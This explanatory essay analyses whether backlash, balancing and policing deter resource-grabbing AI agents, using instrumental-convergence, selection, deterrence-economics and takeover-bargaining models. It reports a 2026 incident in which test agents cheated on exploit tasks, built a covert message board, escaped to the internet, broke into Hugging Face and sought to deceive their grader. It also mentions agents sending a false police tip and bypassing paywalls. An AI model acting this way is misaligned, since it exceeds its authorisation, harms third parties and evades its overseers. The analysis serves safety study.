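# Backlash, balancing and collective policing as penalties on expansionist AI agents

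## The argument that visible expansion is punished

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, with little or no human supervision. An agent is expansionist if it keeps acquiring resources, access or copies of itself beyond what its task or its principals (the people or organisations it works for) allow. A bounded agent has goals that require only limited resources or influence, or that concern only the near future.

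One reply to the two arguments that expansionist agents will tend to win is that openly grabbing resources makes an agent enemies. People may shut it down, withdraw it from sale, sue its maker or write new rules (backlash). States, firms or other AI agents may build up their own strength or join forces to check it (balancing). Some of them may also make sacrifices to detect, stop or punish agents that have harmed others (policing). If these penalties are reliable enough, agents that hold back will do better than agents that expand.

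### Why most goals favour more resources

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them. His standard example, which he worked through in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money for chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks, so it has reason to do both if they would help it win. Resources it acquires early are useful for longer, and acquiring them first keeps others from taking them. It also has reason to copy itself, because once many copies run in different places, losing any one matters less.

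An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the instrumental convergence thesis, and his name for the idea is still used. The thesis holds that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include acquiring resources, staying in existence and keeping one's present goals intact.

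Bostrom argues that even an agent with a satiable goal, one that a finite amount of resources can fully meet, can have reason to keep acquiring resources. An agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to recount them repeatedly, becoming slightly more confident each time that it has succeeded. The benefit of each further check falls steeply but never reaches zero, so the agent keeps acquiring resources as long as doing so has no relevant downside for it and no better option turns up. Discounting the future does not straightforwardly stop this, because it reduces the weight of a later expansion's harms as well as its benefits.

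The paperclip case depends heavily on the proviso about cost, which covers penalties. The hundredth recount is worth so little that a small risk of losing the paperclips would outweigh it. An agent whose goal is better served by every extra unit of resources stands to gain far more for the same risk.

Bostrom himself allows that expansion may not benefit agents that lack easy ways to acquire resources or that compete with others of similar power. He writes that strategic considerations complicate the thesis in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend". The philosopher Adam Bales is more doubtful about the conclusion. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, he lays out the case for expecting AI systems to seek power, but guesses that they will not do so insatiably, because he distrusts parts of the case and expects people to act against the risk. These arguments rest on what goals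 imply, not on measurements of how existing systems behave.

### Why selection might favour the less restrained

The selection argument, unlike instrumental convergence, does not presuppose an agent that reasons about means and ends. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) starts from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants propagate faster than others. He argues that AI agents will meet all three. They can differ in their goals and planning ability, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers adopt some products and drop others.

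He illustrates where this might lead with a hypothetical story about companies that give their agents side-constraints of varying strictness. One agent must never break the law, while another may break it as long as it avoids getting caught, or if the fines would not exceed the profits. The laxer agent has all the stricter one's options and a few more, so it does better on average, and rivals copy it. Software generations can pass in minutes, and in the story most agents soon deceive people and seek power.

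Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent's motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the mild example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. This counts as selfish because it leaves people with less control over what goes on inside those systems.

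Hendrycks compares selfish agents with altruistic ones, which is not quite the same as comparing expansionist agents with bounded ones. A bounded program that everybody installs might spread very well. To conclude that expansionist agents outgrow bounded ones, one must also assume that taking more than the task allows helps an agent spread. It often might, because extra computing power can produce better results, which attract users, but punishment could cancel this advantage.

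A small growth advantage can be enough for expansionist agents to become the majority, as an example with invented numbers shows. At the start, 1 agent in 100 is expansionist, and in each round of copying the expansionist agents grow in number by 20% and the bounded ones by 10%. After 53 rounds, the expansionist agents make up just over half of the population. If enforcers find and remove a tenth of the expansionist agents every round, the growth of the expansionist group drops to 8% (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), below the bounded agents' 10%, and its share of the population shrinks. The break-even removal rate is about 8.3%. The example assumes that enforcers can keep removing the same fraction however numerous the expansionist agents become.

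### The reply as a chain of conditions

The reply is already implicit in the story about side-constraints, where the lax agent breaks the law because the fines are too small. Bostrom similarly observes that people do not have a "drive" to fill in their tax returns, yet doing so is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for most of them because it averts trouble that would get in the way of their other aims. Where enforcement is dependable, agents with very different goals may all have reason to comply.

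Omohundro thought that the chess robot would behave like a sociopath if left to itself, and that human societies usually keep sociopaths from doing harm through laws and enforcement. He wanted a similar legal structure for autonomous systems, in addition to cooperative goals that their designers build in.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers the choice between conflict and cooperation from the perspective of AI systems that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity. He argues that weakness makes such a system less likely to win a conflict, and therefore gives it less motive to start one when it could cooperate. The choice also depends on how much the system expects from cooperation compared with what successful or failed aggression would bring, so a weak system that gets nothing from cooperation might still fight. Shulman suggests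 that if robustly safe AI proves infeasible, people could build systems whose demands for resources are easily satisfied, and could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what cooperation and successful aggression offer.

Shulman's subject is conflict between an AI and humanity. The claim that visible expansion meets punishment is broader, since it also covers smaller grabs, such as unauthorised servers, and enforcers with narrower interests than humanity's. For it to be true, five things have to hold:

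1. Somebody sees the expansion. An odd entry in an access log is enough, provided that someone reads the log and can tell which agent was responsible.
2. Somebody who can act on it has reason to respond. This is not automatic, because the overreach may hurt no one in particular, or may profit the firm that runs the agent.
3. The response comes in time, before the agent is strong enough to withstand it or has placed copies out of reach.
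4. The response costs the agent more than the expansion gained it. Taking back the gains only returns the agent to where it started.
5. The enforcers can bear the cost of responding, and can bear it again the next time.

The argument requires all five conditions to hold, which is less likely than any one of them holding. If each had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold about one time in three. The argument may still work, because the fourth condition is a matter of degree, and a severe enough penalty can in principle make up for a low chance that it occurs.

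### Deterrence and selection

Penalties can favour restraint through deterrence, where an agent holds back because it expects punishment, or through selection, where people remove agents that do not hold back or copy them less. Selection works whether or not those agents foresaw the penalty.

Deterrence works only if the agent looks ahead, knows that the penalty exists, believes it will be applied, and cares about what it would lose. A threat that works never has to be carried out. Selection works even on agents that understand nothing, but it requires actual punishments, repeated across a population over generations. It therefore doesn't help against an agent whose first attempt succeeds outright. Bostrom considers an agent that becomes the first superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability) and may thereby gain a decisive advantage, after which there would be no later round in which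 it could be copied less. Hendrycks thinks it more reasonable to expect many agents that spread and improve gradually, as selection requires.

The two routes can also produce different kinds of agent. An agent that holds back only out of fear will expand once the threat lapses. Bostrom similarly warns that an agent that behaves well because good behaviour happens to serve its goal will stop as soon as circumstances change. Selection may produce agents with no inclination to expand, though it may equally favour those that are hard to catch.

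### What fitness means for software

Hendrycks uses "fitness" to mean the degree to which an AI system propagates. The useful measure of whether expansion is advantageous is how much a type of agent grows or shrinks as a share of all agents, through copying, deployment, imitation or removal.

Shutting down one running copy out of a thousand barely reduces the fitness of the type, and it may matter little to the agent. Bostrom suggests that for software agents, which can make exact duplicates of themselves, the continuity of goals may matter more than the survival of any particular copy. But if a developer retrains a model so that it no longer overreaches, the expansionist type disappears, even though the product keeps its name and customers. Omohundro imagines criminal systems agreeing to such a change, accepting law-abiding terms in their goals to avoid incarceration.

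It is harder to judge whether retirement punishes expansion. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022 in favour of Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. The losing design died out, but its maker carried on by imitating the winner. An AI model can likewise leave descendants after its developer retires it. Even a successor trained from scratch usually inherits architectures, datasets and training environments from the same developer, and Hendrycks counts this as resemblance between generations. If a model learned to overreach because its training environment rewarded it, a developer who withdraws the model but keeps the environment has punished that model without removing the trait.

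### Who might do the punishing

Developers are the best placed to stop, withdraw or retrain an agent, but they also earn money from it. In Hendrycks's story, companies gradually drop human checks for efficiency, and the most intelligent agents work their way into power grids and financial systems, where they are hard to switch off.

States can fine, ban and prosecute. They may also respond to each other's AI programmes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that destabilising AI developments could rupture the balance of power between nations, and a government that fears this has a reason to act before an agent has harmed anyone. Victims have the clearest motive to respond, though often the fewest means. A company whose servers an agent has entered can cut off its access, publicise the intrusion or go to court.

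Other AI agents might act as guards for their owners or as rivals for the same resources. It is unclear whether they would side with people. Bales notes that cooperation among AI systems depends partly on whether humans have anything to offer such an alliance, and on whether the systems have better ways of cooperating with one another than with people. An AI enforcer might also be able to make its threats unusually believable. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro credits Shulman with observing that an agent can add a desire for retribution to its own goals, even retribution that leaves it worse off, and then reveal those goals to other agents to deter them.

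Whoever responds to an expansionist agent spends money, takes risks or loses business, while the benefit goes to everyone the agent would have harmed. This invites free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit without contributing to it. For example, suppose one tenant in a block of flats plays loud music at two in the morning. A neighbour who goes and knocks loses some sleep and risks a feud, but all the neighbours get the quiet they want whether or not they helped, so each waits for somebody else to go. This is second-order free-riding, because the neighbours behave well themselves but leave the enforcing to others.

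## How likely and how large a penalty must be to deter expansion

The economics of crime offers a way to calculate how far a harsh penalty can make up for a low chance of punishment. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence when its expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) exceeds that of using the same time and resources for something else. On this view, criminals have much the same basic motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain or lose.

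### The break-even probability

Suppose that expansion leaves an agent better off than restraint by an amount G if nobody punishes it, and worse off than restraint by L if somebody does. If p is the probability of punishment, the agent's expected gain from expanding is (1 − p)G − pL. This is negative, so an agent that calculates in this way holds back, when

p > G / (G + L).

Let L be 40, in whatever units the agent values. If G is 10, the probability of punishment must exceed 10/50, or 20%, to deter the agent. If G is 100, it must exceed 100/140, or about 71%. If G is 1,000, it must exceed 1,000/1,040, or about 96%.

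An agent can lose only what it has, which limits the loss L, but the gain G can be as large as whatever there is to take. The largest grabs, which people most want to prevent, are therefore the hardest to deter. An agent with very little to lose is hard to deter even when the stakes are modest. If L is 5, deterring a grab worth 10 requires a 67% chance of punishment.

Enforcers can respond by looking harder for large offences and punishing them more. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) that both the penalty and the chance of detection must rise with the size of the offence. If a thief would lose a hand for taking five dollars, he might as well take five thousand. Deleting an AI agent for any breach would have the same flaw, because an agent that had occupied one unauthorised server would have nothing more to lose by occupying a thousand, unless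 the larger intrusion were easier to detect.

Repeated offending also raises the risk of conviction. With a 10% chance of conviction per offence, someone who commits seven offences has a 52% chance of at least one conviction (1 − 0.9⁷). Stigler observes that this gives criminals a strong incentive to make very few attempts at very large sums, and these offences are already the hardest to deter.

He adds that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because people who obey the law may be punished anyway. If enforcers wrongly punish a restrained agent with probability q, then p must exceed (G + qL)/(G + L) to deter expansion. For the grab worth 10, with L at 40, a 10% rate of wrongful punishment raises the threshold from 20% to 28%. An enforcer who can't tell which agent was responsible therefore weakens deterrence both by missing the guilty and by giving the others less reason to behave.

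Tyler (2024) summarises research on people as ranking the likelihood of punishment first in importance for deterrence, its speed second and its severity last. *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of economic research by Chalfin and McCrary (2017), reports considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive legal jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. An AI agent that calculated as Becker assumed would be deterred as much by doubling the fine as by doubling the chance of paying it, but relying on harsh, rarely applied penalties would be rash before anyone has shown that AI agents respond to them.

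### The break-even rate of removal

Selection favors bounded agents over expansionist ones only if enforcers remove expansionist agents fast enough to offset their faster growth. Suppose that, without enforcement, expansionist agents grow in number by 10% a month and bounded agents by 4%. If enforcers remove a share r of the expansionist agents each month, that group grows by a factor of 1.10 × (1 − r). This is below the bounded agents' 1.04 when r exceeds 1 − 1.04/1.10, or about 5.5%.

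At a removal rate of 5.5% a month, an expansionist agent has about an even chance of being removed within a year. If expansion let the expansionist group double every month, enforcers would have to remove 48% of it monthly. If enforcers also mistakenly remove 2% of the bounded agents each month, the original threshold rises from 5.5% to 7.3%.

L doesn't appear in this calculation, so selection can work even on an agent that has nothing to lose.

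### Whether enforcers will carry out the threat

Both calculations take the enforcers' behaviour as given. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks when people would choose to punish. He imagines a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc owned by people to make paperclips. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people can do nothing, or they can spend resources to retake the zinc and punish the AI, for instance by fining it or capping its electricity and computing power. The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft.

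Thompson solves the game by backward induction, which means working out the last move first. After a theft, people will impose a sanction only if doing so would hurt them less than letting the theft go. The AI foresees their choice. If they would impose the sanction, the AI trades, so no sanction is needed. If they wouldn't, it steals, however severe the penalty would have been.

Small thefts therefore go unpunished. If imposing a sanction costs people 20, they would punish a theft that cost them 100 but not one that cost them 5, and an AI that could choose the amount would take just under 20. Thompson accepts that people may tolerate some transgressions by AI, as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. Becker's essay has the same implication. Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that enforcement is itself costly, so some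 amount of crime minimises society's total loss.

This result depends on playing the game only once. People who expected further thefts might punish a small one as a warning, and a system that automatically cut off offenders would make each sanction easier to impose.

Penalties deter only mid-sized grabs once the deterrence formula accounts for the thefts people tolerate. Suppose imposing a sanction harms people by 20 and a punished agent loses 40, while enforcers catch 60% of grabs and each grab harms people by as much as it benefits the agent. People would tolerate grabs worth less than 20, because punishing them would do more harm than the grabs themselves. The agent would still risk grabs worth more than 60, since deterring a grab of 60 already requires a detection rate of 60/(60 + 40), or 60%. Sanctions that harmed people less would make it possible to deter smaller grabs, and better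 detection would make it possible to deter larger ones.

In Thompson's game people always notice a theft and know who committed it. If they catch only some thefts, the outcome again depends on the probability of punishment. Let S be the value to the AI of unpunished theft, E the value of trade and P the loss it suffers when punished. The AI trades if the chance of punishment exceeds (S − E)/(S + P), which is the earlier formula with gains and losses measured against trade. With S at 100 and P at 40, the threshold is 71% if trade is worth nothing and 36% if trade is worth 50. A good legal alternative reduces the extra gain from theft and gives the AI something to lose, so it can relax the ceiling on L without harsher punishment.

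Thompson then considers AIs too strong for anyone to punish. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, the local one may limit what it takes so that they stay. If they can't leave, it may tax them lightly enough that they keep producing. It will show either kind of restraint only if it is patient enough. Suppose it could take 100 now and 10 in every later period, or 40 in every period. It prefers the steady 40 if it values a benefit next period at least two-thirds as much as the same benefit now. In his bleakest case, the AI can take only once, and people produce just enough to live on unless it pays them in advance.

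People do worse in each successive case. They may avoid catastrophe, but an AI that taxes them forever is still an expansionist agent, taking at a rate it can sustain. The argument also assumes that human output remains worth having. Thompson bases this on comparative advantage, since even an AI that produces zinc better than people do may have more valuable uses for its computing power.

### What makes a takeover attempt rational

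The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the same decision from the agent's side, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), and in a longer essay of 2025. Carlsmith compares an AI's best "rogue" option, meaning its best plan for gaining power in ways people did not intend, with its best alternative. The choice depends on five things:

- how likely the AI thinks the attempt is to succeed;
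- how much it values the power it would then have, in the circumstances in which it would have to use it;
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing;
- how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails;
- how satisfied it would be with the alternative.

He illustrates this with an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false identity. The money may be worth far less to her as a fugitive than it would be at home. She may also dislike stealing and like her job. At even odds, she should refrain if she would lose more by failing than she would gain by succeeding, both compared with keeping her job.

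Some failures would do an agent little harm, for example if a hack didn't work and nobody noticed. The probability of punishment, p, can therefore be lower than the probability of failure. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of success, a 30% chance of failing unnoticed and without consequences, and a 20% chance of punishment. The penalty L must then be more than two and a half times the gain G to deter the attempt. An agent that fails unnoticed can also try again.

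Carlsmith thinks that the classic arguments for expecting AI takeover depend heavily on AIs so capable that they could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI has little reason to fear failure and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing, so even a slight preference for the results of takeover is enough to motivate it. If success is less certain, it also matters how much the AI would gain by succeeding and lose by failing. For Bostrom's paperclip-counting AI, even a 1% chance of losing its paperclip would make takeover less appealing.

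Commenters on the 2024 essay disagree about how much the peaceful alternative is worth to an AI. Matthew Barnett argues that an AI could sell its labour and lawfully buy an enormous number of paperclips, whereas war is wasteful and gives everyone whose goals a takeover would hinder, including other AIs, a reason to fight back. Another commenter expects an AI's values to overlap so little with ours that even the best peaceful alternative would be worth almost nothing to it. If so, the threshold in the zinc example would move back towards 71%. Barnett's argument is more convincing for an AI that wants things people can sell it than for one whose goals people would refuse to serve at any price.

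Carlsmith also lists conditions that an AI must meet before such incentives affect it, and these cast doubt on Thompson's assumption of a patient, calculating AI. One condition is that the AI's behaviour results from planning. A language model might be capable of planning but still produce a given output without planning it. If an agent overreaches because training reinforced the habit, threats may have no effect.

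The AI must also care about consequences far enough ahead. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because people can back it up and it has no natural lifespan. But an AI that can last a long time may not care about the distant future, and a model whose developer plans to replace it within months may have little future to protect. Impatience weakens any penalty that arrives late. If delay makes the AI count a loss of 40 as 20, the chance of punishment needed to deter a grab worth 10 rises from 20% to 33%.

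Thompson warns that building short-sighted AIs as a safety measure could backfire, because a powerful one would take everything at once. Carlsmith, by contrast, notes that an AI that must finish a coding task in ten minutes may not have time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be. Both can be right, depending on how quickly the AI would benefit from taking resources. A short horizon removes the motive for long campaigns, but it leaves the motive for quick thefts and makes delayed penalties less effective against them.

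### When power shifts too fast for a bargain

Deterrence is like a bargain in which the agent holds back and people leave it alone. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein examines why such bargains might fail between people and AIs of roughly human-level power. He uses a standard model in which two sides dispute resources and fighting destroys some of them.

Suppose two evenly matched sides are contesting a prize worth 1, and war would destroy a fifth of it. Each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.4. But if each side believes it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 from war, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein considers such disagreement unusually likely, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has been no war between AIs and humans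 to judge the odds from.

Even two sides that agree on their odds of winning may face a commitment problem, meaning that both would prefer some deal to war but can't trust each other to keep it. Goldstein expects this if AIs rapidly become more powerful. Suppose people and an AI have a pot worth 1 to divide this year and another next year. The winner of a war this year would get both pots, but the war would destroy a fifth of each. The AI has a 10% chance of winning now and a 90% chance next year. If they fight now, people can expect 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 and the AI 0.16. Peace would leave the full 2 to divide, so many deals would be better for both.

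The most the AI can hand over this year is the whole first pot, worth 1. People would also need at least 0.44 of the second pot to match what they could expect from war. But next year the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting, so it would leave them no more than 0.28. Even if the AI sincerely wants the deal today, people have reason to attack before it grows stronger. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to strike first. Goldstein compares such preventive attacks to Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

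A slower shift makes agreement possible. If the AI's chance of winning rose only from 10% to 20%, people could expect 0.64 next year even if they had to fight for it. Together with the whole first pot, that exceeds the 1.44 they could expect from war now. Goldstein therefore considers sudden jumps especially dangerous. He expects them because AI capabilities sometimes appear abruptly as developers use more data and computing power, and because AI systems may increasingly improve their successors. Waiting also puts people at a disadvantage, because they need a larger coalition to check a stronger agent.

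Some of the bargains people would most want would themselves shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch has less power in every later dispute. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over letting an AI improve itself, because even a small improvement would make it a little more powerful. This seems slightly too pessimistic, since a rise from 10% to 20% left room for a deal, but people would have to be able to check that the improvement stopped there.

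## How people have responded when AI agents overreached

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible and paused part of its training. Two members of Congress proposed a law that would let the government order such systems shut down. This looks like the backlash that the argument for restraint relies on. OpenAI and outside investigators have published enough for others to check how soon people noticed the overreach, how long they took to act and who suffered as a result.

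The agents were pursuing bounded tasks, so the incident is evidence of how people respond to overreach, not of how they would cope with an agent that sought ever more resources. OpenAI had set them problems from ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

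Giving the agents bounded tasks did not stop them from overreaching. Most already had the right string, which they had worked out by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. They kept collecting credentials and access to get round this check, which OpenAI's program didn't make. Bostrom's paperclip counter similarly keeps acquiring resources after it has met its goal, to be surer that it has met it.

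### From the first signs to the attack

On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on a server that supplied software packages, asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended. By 26 May agents had also used the server to reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both problems around then. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled its response in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

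On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, but the on-call staff let the run continue, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The run continued until late on 4 July, when the volume of agent activity brought down the package server.

The outage got more attention than the alert had. On 5 July responders found that agents had obtained administrator rights over the server, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They spent that day and the next closing the routes they knew about, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

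On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July agents used such credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its production systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions and that the intrusion reached five customer datasets.

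Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese AI model, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Its response may not be the only reason the attack ended. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents still hadn't found the information they were looking for about the scoring program, and the investigators don't know why so many runs ended then.

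Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI began to discover its own part only on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged agents taking over parts of its network. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

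The agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, not the break-in at another company, set off the response. If the agents had left that network alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what they had done. However, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of OpenAI's package server, so they might have made the connection to OpenAI themselves.

### How long the responses took

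| What happened | What people did | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves the first note, 12 May | OpenAI blocks the evaluation, 20 July | 69 |
| Agents first reach the internet through the package server, 26 May | OpenAI blocks the evaluation, 20 July | 55 |
| An alert leads responders to the message board, 27 June | OpenAI blocks the evaluation, 20 July | 23 |
| Agents get into Hugging Face's systems, 11 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 |
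| An alert leads to the wider investigation, 19 July | OpenAI blocks the evaluation, 20 July | 1 |

OpenAI's responders acted within about a day of understanding what they were looking at, and nearly all of the delay came before that. The argument for restraint requires five conditions. The first held in May, when somebody saw the expansion. The second failed because the people who saw it did not alert those in charge of the response, and the people who saw it again in June didn't think it called for stopping the run. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasizes this earlier delay. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

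People outside the company that runs an agent may wait much longer to learn what it has done. On 18 June an AI agent gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days later. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and could defend itself before it knew whose agents were responsible, but a victim that neither notices an intrusion nor hears about it can't respond.

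Developers found more cases when they reviewed their records. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described four kinds of unintended behaviour in a report published on 9 October. One agent had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, and others had bypassed paywalls, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Anthropic says the effects were minimal. If small overreaches usually surface in retrospective reviews, the chance of punishment at the time is probably low, and so far that chance has depended on how closely developers check their own agents.

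### Who bore the penalties

Most of the individual agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped any response from OpenAI because their runs had ended before it knew about them. A penalty that takes 23 days to arrive is too late for an agent that exists for a few days. The agents did reason about being disqualified by the scoring program, but many responded by looking for ways to deceive it instead of holding back.

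OpenAI treated the research model that drove the attack far more harshly. By 23 July it had shut down all the work that it knew of that used that family of models. It found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It also stopped training and running the model's derivatives, and moved the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) into restricted storage. This is close to the maximum fitness penalty, since the model's share of running agents fell to roughly zero. OpenAI gave up little, though, because it had never intended to release the model.

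GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI did sell, fared better. Agents running on it reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Sol was nevertheless still in OpenAI's products when the company launched its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. OpenAI had a reason to treat the two models differently, because it found that running a model with ChatGPT's instructions and software could cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure in these evaluations more than a hundredfold. Still, the model that OpenAI kept was also the one with paying customers.

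The fate of the trait matters more to the selection argument than the fate of either model. OpenAI found in its review that attempts to search for hidden files, inspect system settings and probe the limits of the available tools became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training then reinforced these attempts, so selection inside the company was favouring overreach before anyone noticed. Hendrycks described competition between companies producing this result, but here it arose within a single developer that wasn't trying to produce it and had no rival to copy.

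OpenAI then tried to train the behaviour out. It built a test, modelled on the incident, that gives an agent a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards used in products, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If that result holds in other situations, selection has worked as it is supposed to, removing the expansionist trait while the product line survived. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and based it on one known incident.

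Later events suggest the problem persisted. In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The same month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The Astra line lost one release, which was a real penalty for a commercial model. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with wider monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests, as InfoCity reported in *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The new version cost customers 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*.

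### How long the pauses lasted

OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It also said that it had not paused all research or training, and Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and product work continued.

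The second pause followed the September escape and covered OpenAI's most capable models. It ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found several ways out, including previously unknown software flaws, and the company fixed these before it resumed training.

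The two pauses were partial and lasted 25 days in total. They gave OpenAI time to make repairs, which may have mattered more than the punishment. Their weakness as a penalty was that OpenAI itself decided when they began, what they covered and when they ended. OpenAI presented the first pause as proof that it would slow or stop development when it could not make a system safe enough. That is a fair description of what it did, but it gives other people little to rely on, since a company under more commercial pressure could decide differently.

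Part of the burden also fell on Hugging Face, which had to stop the intruders, replace its credentials and investigate. By late July it had published an in-depth account, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Fortune reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies had publicly pressed OpenAI for details. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after first admitting its involvement.

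The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Wijk and colleagues, they took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that, like any invited inspector, they had a conflict of interest. They knew their findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. A month later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was investigating METR itself, as Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. Whatever the FTC's reasons, METR would probably have avoided the burden of a federal investigation by staying out of the matter.

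### What governments and voters did

The quickest political response was the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to remain able to slow or shut down those systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. On 26 November the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

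The bill might not apply to the incident that prompted it. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents that occur outside "structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and came mainly from a model that OpenAI had never released.

The fines may also be too small for the largest developers. A company with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue from a system takes in over $20 million a day, so it could defy a shutdown order and still bring in more than the maximum fine. Revenue is not profit, and a government has other ways to make a company obey. But the fines are capped while the company's potential gain is not, which is the same problem found in the economics of deterrence.

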